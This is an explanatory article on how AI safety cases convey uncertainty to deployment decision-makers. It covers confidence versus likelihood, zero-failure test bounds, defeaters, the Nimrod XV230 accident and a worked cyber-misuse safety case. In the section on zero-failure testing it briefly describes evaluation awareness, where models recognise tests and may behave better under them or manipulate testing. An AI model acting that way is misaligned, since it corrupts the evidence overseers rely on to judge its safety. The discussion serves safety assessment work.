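# Communicating uncertainty in AI safety cases and deployment decisions

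## Safety cases, deployment decisions and kinds of uncertainty

A safety case is a reasoned explanation, backed by evidence, of why a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear power stations, chemical plants and oil platforms, and developers of advanced AI have adopted the practice in the last few years. Before a system goes into use, a person or organisation has to decide whether to approve it, reject it or wait. The evidence is never complete, because tests cover only a small sample of what users will ask of the system, and the system or its surroundings may change soon after release. A safety case therefore has to tell decision-makers what its writers do not know as well as what they know.

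Calling a system "safe enough" involves a judgement. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. Analysts can try to measure the risk, for instance as likelihood multiplied by severity, but reasonable people will disagree about how much of it to accept.

### The parts of a safety case

According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), every safety case has four components: objectives the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for the arguments, and a scope within which all this holds. Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to check incoming chest X-rays and move urgent ones to the front of the queue. A minimal safety case might run as follows.

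- Top-level claim: using version 1 of the system to order the X-ray queue for adult patients at this hospital poses no unacceptable risk of harm from late diagnosis.
- Sub-claim A: the system marks fewer than 1 in 100 urgent X-rays as routine.
- Sub-claim B: a radiologist reads every X-ray within 24 hours, whatever its mark.
- Reasoning: the system can hurt a patient only by delaying a reading. If wrong marks are rare and the delays are short, the remaining harm falls below the limit that the hospital's board set in advance.
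- Evidence: for A, a test on 300 urgent X-rays from the hospital's records, with no misses; for B, six months of logs showing when radiologists read each image.

The weak point is the word "only", because if radiologists glance more quickly at images marked routine, patients can come to harm even when both sub-claims are true. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) call such a premise a side-claim, and they want writers to state it openly and support it with its own evidence. Assurance 2.0 is their stricter method for writing assurance cases, which use the same form of argument for any important property of a system, including safety.

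A test report on the hospital's system would give only the result for the 300 X-rays, and the reader would have to work out whether 300 was enough and what a miss would lead to. AI companies also publish system cards when they release models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, for example, gives the results of a wide range of tests run before deployment. A risk report is broader. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, Anthropic periodically assesses the overall risk from its models, considering both their capabilities and its safeguards, and publishes the assessment. A risk report comes closer to a safety case because it has to contain reasoning and reach a verdict, but it covers a company's overall risk at a given date. A safety case covers one system in one setting and lays out the steps from evidence to verdict so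 that a critic can challenge each step.

### From reactors to language models

Britain's Nuclear Installations Act of 1965 required every nuclear plant to obtain a licence, and a standard condition of the licence requires an adequate safety case. Wilkinson (2002) recounts in *Safety Cases* how disasters did much to spread the idea. An explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974. A second chemical disaster, at Seveso in Italy in 1976, was followed by a European directive, and from 1984 British manufacturers handling dangerous substances had to write safety reports. The offshore oil industry resisted safety cases until the Piper Alpha platform disaster killed 167 men in 1988. Barrell (1992), who then ran Britain's offshore safety division, remarked that it often takes a major accident to make industry and government reconsider their rules.

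These regimes moved the burden of proof to the operator. Older regulations told a factory owner what to do, such as having an appointed person test each safety device on a power press after setting the tools. Under a safety case regime, the regulator sets a goal and the operator has to show how the plant meets it. This approach is appealing for AI because nobody yet knows what the detailed rules should be. In 2024 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) began a research programme on safety cases for models more capable than those of the time. It noted that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already written versions of the idea into their policies.

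Some safety engineers think AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the substance. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out that engineers in other industries start the safety case at the design stage and maintain it until the system is retired. AI safety cases mostly concern deployment, and their argument tends to be that testers looked for dangerous behaviour and did not find it. On this view, aircraft are safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and a test flight without a crash is a small part of the evidence.

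Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, warn that the kind of reasons used to show that aircraft are safe may be unavailable for machine learning, since a trained network lacks the designed structure that could supply them. If so, AI safety cases will continue to rely heavily on tests, and their strength will depend largely on what tests can establish. Buhl and colleagues also concede that there is little empirical evidence from other fields that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

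### The decision and the people who take it

A decision-maker with a safety case can refuse the system, approve it, approve it with operating limits, or ask for more evidence. The hospital's board might approve the X-ray system for adults only, or for weekdays when enough radiologists are on duty. For a driverless car, the limits would concern roads, speeds and weather. Approval with limits is the ordinary outcome in established industries. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave, the British judge who led the inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod military aircraft, endorses advice from two York engineers. They advise that a safety case should argue "the risks are controlled" and avoid arguing "the system is safe", since systems normally enter service with limitations.

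Assessors should be able to ask for more evidence without judging a system unsafe, because an insufficient case mostly shows a problem with the argument rather than with the system. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that assessors finish with a written "sentencing statement", in which they judge the system adequately safe, judge it unsafe, or declare the case insufficient to make a judgement. After either of the last two verdicts, the system should stay out of use for now, because the convention Buhl and colleagues describe is to treat a system as unsafe until somebody makes a convincing argument that it is safe.

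Usually the developer prepares the case, an internal or outside reviewer examines it, and a board or regulator decides. The developer writes the case because it knows the system best and creates the risk. The reviewer's role is partly to counter the developer's bias, since people who set out to prove a system safe tend to conclude that it is, whether or not they are right. In Britain's high-hazard industries, the regulator can prohibit an activity whose case has serious shortcomings. Wilkinson notes that once the regulator accepts a case, running the plant in a way that departs from it is an offence. Anthropic's policy, by contrast, is voluntary. The company provides for outside review of its risk reports and writes that it would probably be best for third parties to determine which developers' arguments are adequate.

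### Likelihood and confidence

Readers can take "the risk is low" as a statement about likelihood or about confidence. Likelihood is the claimed probability of a harmful event. Confidence is how strongly the evidence and argument justify believing the claim. If the supplier of the X-ray system says that it misses 1 urgent image in 1,000, but the only support is a trial on ten images, the stated likelihood of a miss is low and so is the confidence in that figure.

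Low confidence in a claimed miss rate can matter more than the rate itself. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident in a supplier's figure of 1 in 1,000 and thinks the true rate could be 1 in 20 if that figure is wrong. The average is then 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0059, or about 6 in 1,000. That is six times the claimed rate, and most of it comes from the possibility that the claim is false. Cutting the claimed rate to 1 in 10,000 would barely lower this average, so better evidence for the claim would help more.

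The same gap appears in practice. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of its models automating research and development was very low. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by the independent AI evaluator METR, found that this argument rested primarily on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff, because most of the company's tests of autonomy had become too easy for the models. According to a news story carried by Webull, the company rated the risk low in August but said it was less confident in that assessment than in previous reports, again because its tests no longer registered improvements in the models. A board member who saw only the rating would have missed the drop in confidence, which was the more useful information.

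### Which doubts more testing can reduce

Confidence can be low for different reasons, and more testing helps with only some of them. It helps most when the sample is small. A system could read ten X-rays correctly by luck, but it is less likely to read three hundred correctly that way, and we can calculate how quickly the uncertainty shrinks as the sample grows.

Other doubts concern the assumptions about the world that the writers used to interpret their tests. The hospital assumed that its old X-rays resemble next year's, and that the specialist who labelled them could tell urgent from routine. If the labelling catches only 80% of real misses, every miss rate calculated from the test is too low by a fifth, and another thousand images labelled by the same specialist would not reduce the error. A different kind of test can help, such as having a second specialist relabel a sample. Bloomfield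 and Rushby give a related example, in which engineers had checked their method of marking test results against the previous version of a system, a check that may be useless once the requirements have changed.

Another kind of uncertainty comes from scenarios that nobody listed. A typical safety case lists hazards and deals with each, so it also depends on the list being complete. Running more tests on the listed hazards does not help show that it is. Open-ended searching, for instance by outside attackers or by the staff who will use the system, provides some evidence, but failing to think of other hazards is weak evidence that there are none.

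Finally, conditions can change after deployment, as when the hospital buys a new scanner or the supplier updates the model. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) uses the term "contextual doubt" for doubts about external conditions beyond the developer's control, and mentions monitoring during operation as one way to manage them. Tests before release cannot establish what will be true afterwards, though repeated tests can catch a change once it has happened. Writers can also give the case an expiry condition. In their sketch for an AI model, Buhl and colleagues allow a margin for one year of expected improvement in the tools and prompts around the model, and for some further training. If changes exceed that margin, the developer must prepare a new case.

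### What zero failures can show

The uncertainty that comes from a limited sample can be calculated exactly, which is useful because many AI safety claims rest on tests in which nothing went wrong.

Suppose that each trial fails with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others. The chance of one success is 1 − p, so the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a clean run would be a surprising piece of luck. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which the chance of a clean run has dropped to 5%:

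(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

For the hospital's 300 X-rays, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 0.99% and the shortcut gives 1%. The test therefore narrowly supports sub-claim A, a miss rate below 1 in 100. If the hospital takes 2,000 urgent X-rays a year, the result is still compatible with about 20 misses a year. The 95% confidence level means that a system with a miss rate above 1% would get through 300 X-rays without a miss less than one time in twenty. It is not the probability that the true rate is below 1%, which would depend on what one believed before the test. The limit also assumes that there were no misses and that the test was not restarted after a failure. A single miss among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and testers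 who start again after each failure will eventually get 300 successes in a row from almost any system.

Demonstrating a small failure rate this way takes many trials. A limit of 1 in 1,000 requires about 3,000 trials without a failure. For airliners, where regulators want catastrophic failures at no more than about one in a billion flight hours, the same rule would require three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of flying. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, explain how aviation avoids the need for so much testing. If the design and its verification already justify 95% confidence that the system has no critical faults, n hours without failure make another 10 × n hours without critical failure likely. Regulators can then extend approval gradually as experience builds up. AI developers mostly lack that prior confidence, for the reasons given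 above, so they have to rely on something closer to the original rule.

Even the basic formula assumes that the trials are independent and represent real use. Both assumptions are doubtful in AI testing. Three hundred prompts made by rewording thirty originals may give little more information than the originals alone, and for n = 30 the limit is 9.5%. Attackers choose inputs because they work, so a random sample of ordinary requests does not represent deliberate misuse.

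Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, is a harder problem. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the formula gives a limit only on its failure rate under test. Ten thousand more trials would tighten that limit but leave the failure rate in real use unknown. Model updates cause a simpler problem, because the limit applies only to the version tested. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, observe that many applications run on another company's model, which can change without notice. The application's owner may then be relying on 300 trials of an earlier version.

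### Defeaters and residual doubts

Assurance 2.0 lets writers record problems like these inside the argument, next to the step that each one threatens. They first record a vague worry ("something is wrong here") as a doubt. After investigating, they either dismiss the doubt or refine it into a defeater, which is a specific reason to distrust a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of reasoning. Some defeaters undercut a claim, meaning that the evidence is too weak or too loosely connected to support it, while others rebut it, meaning that there is evidence against the claim itself. Until somebody resolves the defeater, the claim it threatens counts as unsupported rather than false, because a bad argument can still have a true conclusion.

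Bloomfield and Rushby allow three responses to a defeater, and the hospital might need all of them. One defeater of sub-claim A is that the 300 X-rays all came from one scanner. If the records show images from every scanner in the building, the hospital has refuted it, and the refutation stays on file for anyone who later has the same worry. Another defeater, that radiologists hurry over images marked routine, may turn out to be true. It is then sustained, and the hospital has to change something. It could hide the mark from the radiologist and revise the argument to match. A third defeater, that a rare condition may be missing from the test images, is true of any test of this size. The hospital can neither refute nor remove it, so it must either keep the system out of use or openly accept it as a residual doubt.

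To accept a residual doubt, the writers must show that the chance of being wrong to accept it, combined with the worst consequences if they are, stays below a threshold for concern. A doubt above the threshold is "significant" and cannot be residual. Below it, a doubt is "minor" if many like it could add up to something serious, and "negligible" if even a large number could not. A group of minor doubts is "manageable" when their number and combined severity stay under the threshold. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of software warnings that a computer cannot settle and a fallible human has to review. Ten such warnings might be acceptable, but a hundred might not. Somebody therefore has to count the doubts across the whole case, since an assessor who considers each one separately could accept them all and still approve an unsafe system.

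## The Nimrod safety case: unresolved hazards that decision-makers did not see

In 2004, British defence ministry officials signed off work on a safety case for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force (RAF) maritime patrol aircraft, even though many of the hazards it listed were unresolved and nobody had openly accepted them as residual doubts. One of those hazards probably destroyed an aircraft two years later. The failure lay in how people recorded and reported their doubts, which could happen with any system, including AI.

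On 2 September 2006, the Nimrod XV230 refuelled from a tanker aircraft during a mission over Afghanistan. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* describes the sequence of events. Eleven minutes after refuelling, the crew reported warnings of a fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor. They turned towards Kandahar and sent a mayday call. Their last radio contact came five minutes after the first warning. A Harrier pilot flying above them then reported that the Nimrod had exploded. All 14 people on board died.

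The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, to examine the wider causes, and he published *The Nimrod Review* (2009) three years after the accident. In its executive summary, available in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he concludes that fuel most probably overflowed during refuelling and caught fire on a hot-air duct in the No. 7 tank dry bay. The next most likely source was a leak from a fuel coupling. These are judgements of probability because most of the wreckage disappeared. An RAF board of inquiry had already concluded that escaped fuel probably caught fire on the duct, and British and American air accident investigators confirmed the board's main conclusions. The evidence that made an overflow the most likely source emerged only during Haddon-Cave's review.

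The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, published by the Military Aviation Authority, the regulator Britain later set up for military flying, states that it is at least as likely as not that nothing on the aircraft broke. In that case, the fuel valve and the duct both worked as designed, and the danger came from having them so close together. Engineers had fitted the duct in about 1969, extended it for a cooling system in about 1979 and added permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. Somebody had to consider all three changes together to see the hazard, and safety cases exist to prompt that kind of work.

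### From the hazard list to the signatures

Three organisations worked on the safety case between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases. The Nimrod Integrated Project Team, the group in the defence ministry that managed the fleet, was the customer and carried out the third phase. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

BAE had to identify and assess the hazards. According to Haddon-Cave's executive summary, BAE's staff left 40% of them "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Nobody had finished dealing with the open hazards, and the unclassified ones had no risk rating. A hazard could be both, so adding the two figures would count some hazards twice. Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot duct, was both open and unclassified.

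At handover meetings in 2004, BAE's representatives gave the impression that they had completed the task properly and that it could be signed off. Haddon-Cave found that they deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open or unclassified. For many of these hazards, the reports offered only a vague recommendation that "further work" was required. In a speech years later, Haddon-Cave recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. QinetiQ's representatives signed without having read any of BAE's reports, and the project team signed without reading them carefully.

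The project team then had to "sentence" the outstanding hazards, which meant deciding how serious each one was and whether the RAF could accept it. The team rated H73 "Tolerable".

The word "complete" probably caused much of the misunderstanding at the handover. A contractor can complete its work by delivering reports while the hazards in them remain unresolved. The 40% figure would have shown this difference, but it would have been a poor guide on its own, because forty trivial open hazards in a hundred might matter less than one hazard like H73. The signers also needed to know which open hazards could destroy an aircraft.

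Disclosure alone might not have saved XV230. The project team did eventually consider H73 and still gave it the wrong rating. A team confident in the aircraft might have seen the full list in 2004, signed anyway and reached the same rating a few months later.

### Thirty years of flying as evidence

Haddon-Cave traced that confidence to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. On that assumption, the safety case only had to document that the aircraft was safe. Martin Anderson, a human factors specialist whom Haddon-Cave consulted, writes in Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* that the safety case's writers therefore looked for old design data and other historical documents that would demonstrate safety. Haddon-Cave called this work "archaeological", and it left little room for looking for gaps.

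The resulting errors, as the Military Aviation Authority lists them, were mostly about things that someone could have checked:

- The writers credited the dry bay with a fire detection and suppression system. It had neither.
- They wrote that the hot duct operated only while the engines were starting. Crews routinely used it throughout the flight, to supply the extra cooling system.
- They relied on insulation to keep the duct's surface cooler. The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and did not cover some parts at all.
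- They put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours and called it "improbable".

The estimate of one leak per million flying hours is easy to check against maintenance records. In 1988, long before work on the safety case began, maintainers were finding about 30 coupling leaks a year. At the estimated rate, 30 leaks would take 30 million flying hours, equivalent to about 3,400 aircraft flying continuously for a year. The comparison is rough because the estimate may have been for a single coupling, and an aircraft has many. Still, anyone who compared the estimate with the records would have wanted to know where it came from.

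The claim about fire suppression was worse than an ordinary mistake because it reassured readers about fire in that compartment, which made them less likely to question the rest of the argument about it.

A clean service record, like a clean test run, is evidence of safety only under the conditions it covers. Nimrod's first twenty years of flying gave no evidence about the safety of refuelling equipment that engineers installed in about 1989. The RAF also used the aircraft much more heavily from the late 1990s, in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, while the fleet aged and the ministry kept postponing its retirement. Anderson repeats a remark from the review that an analyst who looked only at past incidents could have called the Challenger space shuttle or the Piper Alpha platform safe the day before it was destroyed.

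In any case, the Nimrod's safety record included earlier incidents. Crews had seen fuel escape from the valve during refuelling, run back along the outside of the fuselage and seep in through joints further aft. In November 2004, the year of the handover meetings, the hot duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call", but the people responsible treated it as a one-off and did not reconsider the safety case.

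### What each party could have asked

BAE's engineers could have asked the crews and maintainers at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's base, when the duct was hot and how often couplings leaked. Haddon-Cave found that nobody at Kinloss took part in preparing the safety case and that very few people there knew it existed. Before the handover, BAE's managers should also have asked whether their customer understood how much remained unresolved.

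QinetiQ's staff were there to ask what the other two parties had missed, but they never clarified their role, and the person they sent to the critical meeting was inadequately briefed. Even without special knowledge of the Nimrod, an adviser could have asked how many hazards were still open, which of them could kill the crew, and what evidence supported the protections in the reports. An adviser who had not read the reports could also have declined to sign, or formally recorded their dissent before approval.

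The project team had the most reason to ask questions, because the ministry would carry the risk. It had handed management of the task to a relatively junior person without adequate supervision, and had failed to appoint an independent safety adviser to audit the result properly. Before signing, the team's leader should have asked what risk the RAF would be accepting if it flew the aircraft the next day with the hazards as they stood. Somebody should also have asked why H73 was tolerable before calling it that. If the answer was the fire suppression system, a visit to the dry bay would have shown whether it had one.

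Cost-cutting and reorganisation gave people reasons not to ask questions. *The Nimrod Review*'s chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction* describes a logistics organisation that aimed to cut its output costs by 20% between 2000 and 2005/06, during a long series of reorganisations. Aerossurance reports that a former senior RAF officer told Haddon-Cave that officers were once expected to keep a firm grip on airworthiness, but that by 2004 promotion depended on controlling costs. This pressure helps explain why someone might sign carelessly more than it explains why BAE did not disclose the open hazards.

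In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, BAE acknowledged failings in how it had applied its own procedures and apologised unreservedly. This admission was narrower than Haddon-Cave's finding of deliberate non-disclosure. His inquiry had no statutory powers, worked in ministry premises and borrowed some of its staff from the ministry. Hugh Pennington nonetheless thought the inquiry's conclusions and its naming of individuals left no doubt about its independence, as he wrote in *Normalisation of Deviance*, his review for the *London Review of Books*.

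### Shorter cases and named duty holders

Haddon-Cave recommended that the ministry keep safety cases but bring them in-house and rename them "Risk Cases", so that people would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. He wanted them to be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". The military defined a safety case as a compelling argument that a system is safe. He proposed the more modest "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP". ALARP, or "as low as reasonably practicable", is the British standard under which an operator must keep reducing a risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth.

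Front-line maintainers and operators were to have a major role in writing these documents, and each type of aircraft was to have one concise case and one risk register. Previously, people could read the whole Nimrod safety case only at a single computer terminal at a BAE site in Chadderton.

A short safety case can also mislead, as a PowerPoint presentation can. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at York whose warnings Haddon-Cave endorsed, describes a trap called "the approximation to the truth". The writer claims that all identified hazards have acceptable mitigations and refers the reader to the hazard log, which shows a messier picture. Shortening a case helps only if the writers cut the right things. Haddon-Cave complained that military safety cases gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, which suggests cutting material on trivial hazards first and keeping every unresolved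 catastrophic hazard on the first page. The rest can go into a register of open doubts.

The other main reform concerned who accepts the risk. Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the defence secretary's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations in *Nimrod Review*, a statement from December of that year. The accepted recommendations included an independent airworthiness authority and an "entirely new Duty Holder structure". A duty holder is a named person in the front-line command who answers for the risk to life from flying. The Military Aviation Authority now requires those accountable for that risk to use a safety case to show how they manage it.

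This makes it less likely that a contractor, an adviser and a project team will each leave responsibility to the others, but it does not by itself make anyone read the reports. People signed the Nimrod work too, and Haddon-Cave was later able to name and criticise ten individuals. The reform depends on the duty holder knowing which hazards are unresolved when signing.

### Whether the method deserved to survive

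The Nimrod is the standard example for critics of safety cases. Sujan and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Science*, report the criticism that poor practice has contributed to accidents by encouraging a "tick-box" approach. They also cite studies that found little evidence that safety cases work as a regulatory tool, including one by Nancy Leveson, probably the method's best-known critic.

Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly, but warned that they can become a "comfort blanket". He believed that a Nimrod safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have prevented the loss of XV230. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) takes this as support for the view that safety cases are crucial if people use them effectively.

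His counterfactual is plausible, because the facts that would have exposed H73 were already in maintenance records, crews' experience and the aircraft itself. But it shows only that a careful search would have found the hazard, and engineers can search carefully without writing a safety case. The accident also shows that a bad safety case can be worse than none if it leads people to believe in protection they don't have. Haddon-Cave's reforms are a reasonable response to both points, though the defence of safety cases would be much stronger with evidence that the reformed version prevents accidents.

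The Ministry of Defence is now extending its rules to AI through *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive known as JSP 936, which is its main policy on adopting the technology safely and responsibly. A summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists five principles that the ministry's AI must follow: human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability (*JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)*, 2024). The directive also covers safety and assurance across a system's life.

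In a regulatory notice, the Military Aviation Authority (2025) warns that AI may bring safety risks that are difficult to quantify in the overall safety case. The difficulty is greatest with low-level requirements, the detailed specifications against which engineers check ordinary software. The authority does not think it can yet prescribe a solution without "architectural mitigation", designing the surrounding system to contain the AI's errors. Some AI hazards may therefore legitimately stay unclassified because nobody yet knows how to rate them, and a duty holder will need to be told which ones before signing.

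## A cyber-misuse safety case: turning doubts into a number

The officials who signed off the Nimrod work did not know how many hazards were still open. They could have learned this from a list, but a long list is hard to weigh, and some researchers would like to give decision-makers a single figure for the confidence that a whole safety case justifies. One attempt to calculate such a figure for an AI system concerns cyberattacks. It starts from the template in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), which was written at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and at AISI.

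The template uses an inability argument, meaning an argument that a system is safe because it could not cause the harm even without safeguards. Goemans and colleagues chose this type because it is the simplest and developers in 2024 mostly relied on it. The template is still useful as a worked method, but it does not assess current systems. By 2026 leading models have strong cyber capabilities, so their developers would have to argue that safeguards prevent the model from causing harm, or that it can be trusted to behave well.

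### From "no unacceptable cyber risk" to a seven-day limit

The top-level claim is that "deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Goemans and colleagues set no numerical threshold for "unacceptable" because they thought nobody could yet evaluate one reliably. They split the claim into two parts, one about conventional attacks and one about novel attacks.

For conventional attacks, the developer lists ways someone could use the model to do harm. Each combines an attacker, a method and a target. One example is a technical non-expert looking for weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer tests the model on "capture the flag" exercises, where the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. The claim holds if the model cannot raise the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

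Nobody can write such a test for a novel attack, which by definition resembles nothing seen before. Here the template relies on the developer to monitor for new kinds of attack after release, revise the safety case when one appears, and take the system offline if the case no longer holds. Goemans and colleagues record two defeaters: harm could spread faster than monitors can notice and respond, and developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. Withdrawing an open-source model hardly works, since other people already have copies.

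This half of the argument depends on the developer noticing attacks and stopping them. It relies little on the model being incapable, so it matters at least as much for a highly capable model.

Every claim in the template is either true or false. Goemans and colleagues suggested that later work could assign each claim a probability and carry these probabilities up to the top-level claim. Steve Barrett and colleagues tried this three months later in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, using Assurance 2.0. They expanded the part about novel attacks to include a specific promise that the developer will detect a new type of attack and take the system offline within seven days. Three leaf claims, which rest directly on evidence, support this promise.

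- Detection: incident monitoring detects every novel attack within one day.
- Revision: staff update the safety case within five days of detection.
- Withdrawal: the developer takes the system offline within one day of the top-level claim becoming false.

Stage lengths of one, five and one give a total of seven if each stage starts as soon as the previous one ends. The safety case states this condition as a side-claim so that a reviewer can ask whether a weekend or a dispute between managers might delay the next stage.

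The seven days matter because another branch relies on the claim that a novel attack would not do more than $1 billion of damage in that time. The evidence is that no earlier novel attack did that much damage in the seven days after it was detected. A reviewer might object that this record starts at detection and so leaves out any earlier damage. Barrett and colleagues call the details hypothetical and do not present the argument as strong.

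They attach a defeater to the evidence for detection: attackers have launched novel attacks, without AI, that stayed undetected for many weeks. They think it quite likely that an investigation would sustain this defeater, because attackers work to avoid detection. The study cites the Stuxnet worm and the Pegasus spyware, which both went unnoticed for long periods. If the doubt is significant, the safety case fails. To continue the exercise, they assume that monitoring would eventually find every attack, and they treat slow detection as a minor residual doubt. That is generous, because the claim is about speed, and the seven-day promise would be false if detection took three weeks.

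Anyone who accepts slow monitoring as a residual doubt must also estimate how likely a missed attack is and how much harm it would do. Both estimates are difficult because the developer is monitoring for the very reason that nobody can describe these attacks in advance. Barrett and colleagues suspect that the same problem will affect other AI safety cases that rely on monitoring for unknown harms. They suggest putting more weight on resilience, which would mean arguing that society could withstand an attack that got through.

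### Multiplying confidences and adding doubts

Suppose that the evidence justifies confidence of 0.6 in detection, 0.9 in revision and 0.8 in withdrawal. The seven-day promise needs all three to be true. One way to combine them is to multiply:

0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.432.

The other way is to add up the doubts, where the doubt in a claim is 1 minus the confidence in it. The doubts of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2 add up to 0.7, which leaves a confidence of 0.30.

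The answers differ because they treat overlap between failures differently. Out of 100 equally likely scenarios, detection would fail in 40, revision in 10 and withdrawal in 20. If no two failures ever occur in the same scenario, 70 scenarios contain a failure and 30 do not. If the failures overlap as much as possible, the 10 and the 20 all fall within the 40, and 60 scenarios are free of failure. The probability that all three claims hold therefore lies between 0.30 and 0.60, depending on the overlap. Adding the doubts always gives the lower limit of this range, so it is safe however the claims are related. Multiplication assumes the amount of overlap that occurs when the failure of one claim does not change the probability that the others fail.

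The independence assumption is doubtful here. Barrett and colleagues point out that the same budget and the same people may support all three stages, so a developer that neglects one stage may well neglect the others. They list independence as an assumption of both methods, but adding doubts does not require it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) make this correction when they rework the same example in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*.

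They also find a better justification for multiplying. The revision claim concerns what happens within five days *of detection*, so confidence in it is already confidence that revision succeeds given that detection has. The withdrawal claim likewise takes the earlier stages for granted. When each probability is conditional on the previous steps, their product is exact, by the chain rule of probability:

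P(all three) = P(detection) × P(revision, given detection) × P(withdrawal, given both).

The product is exact only if the person who supplied the 0.9 understood the question this way. Someone thinking about revision in general would have been answering a different question.

So far the calculation covers only the evidence. Barrett and colleagues also count doubts about the reasoning. Each leaf claim has a side-claim, for example that a rehearsal of the emergency shutdown represents what would happen in a real emergency, and a further side-claim says that the three stages follow one another without delay. They assume these values:

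| Part of the argument | Confidence from the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim |
|---|---|---|
| Detection within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Revision within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Withdrawal within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| No delay between the stages | – | 0.8 |

Including doubts about the reasoning cuts the product by more than half, to about 0.17. It also lowers the lower limit to 0, because all the doubts now add up to 1.5 and confidence cannot be negative.

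Barrett and colleagues then worked backwards from a target of 95% confidence in the seven-day promise. If the doubt is spread evenly, each of the seven components needs confidence of about 99.3%. At this level the two methods give almost the same result, 0.9927 from taking the seventh root of 0.95 and 0.9929 from dividing a doubt of 0.05 equally among the components. Barrett and colleagues think such confidence would be extremely hard to justify for any of these claims. The fragment is also only a small part of the whole case. By the same arithmetic, a case with 100 components would need about 99.95% for each, and even 95% overall may be too low where the harm could be catastrophic.

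A result near zero is therefore poor evidence that a system is dangerous. Both methods penalise thoroughness, because every extra claim that is less than certain lowers the total. A writer who left out the side-claims would get a higher score for a worse argument. Bloomfield and Rushby, who proposed both methods, no longer recommend either for general use.

The numbers are more useful for comparisons. Barrett and colleagues asked which of two defeaters the developer should investigate first, slow detection or evidence that managers under pressure would not follow the shutdown procedure. They supposed that refuting the first would raise confidence in the detection evidence from 0.6 to 0.85, which would raise the total from 0.17 to 0.25. Refuting the second would raise the withdrawal figure from 0.8 to 0.9, but the total only to 0.20. The developer should therefore start with slow detection,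 especially since Barrett and colleagues judged it easier to investigate. This ranking could hold even if all the inputs were somewhat wrong.

### Asking a panel of language models

Barrett and colleagues assumed the inputs 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 for illustration, but they also proposed a way to obtain such values and tried it on the eight defeaters in the original template. Their approach adapts the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. Lacking human experts, they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave each copy a role such as economist or policy analyst. The panel stopped after five rounds, or earlier if the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points. The final answer was a weighted average that gave more weight to copies whose estimates changed less between rounds.

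In an initial test, the panel answered 100 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, all posted after the model's training data ended. Its probabilities were better calibrated than those of the site's users, meaning that events it gave a 70% chance, for example, happened closer to 70% of the time. Over ten runs of the whole procedure on the defeaters, the panel estimated a 71% chance that harm could outpace monitoring and a 67% chance that incentives would discourage a shutdown, each with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points between runs.

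Anyone can repeat this procedure, which is an advantage over asking three colleagues in a meeting. But close agreement between runs shows only that the procedure is stable. All ten runs used the same model, so they share its errors about cybersecurity, and averaging does not remove them. The weighting may make this worse, since it gives more weight to copies that keep the same answers, whether or not those answers are right.

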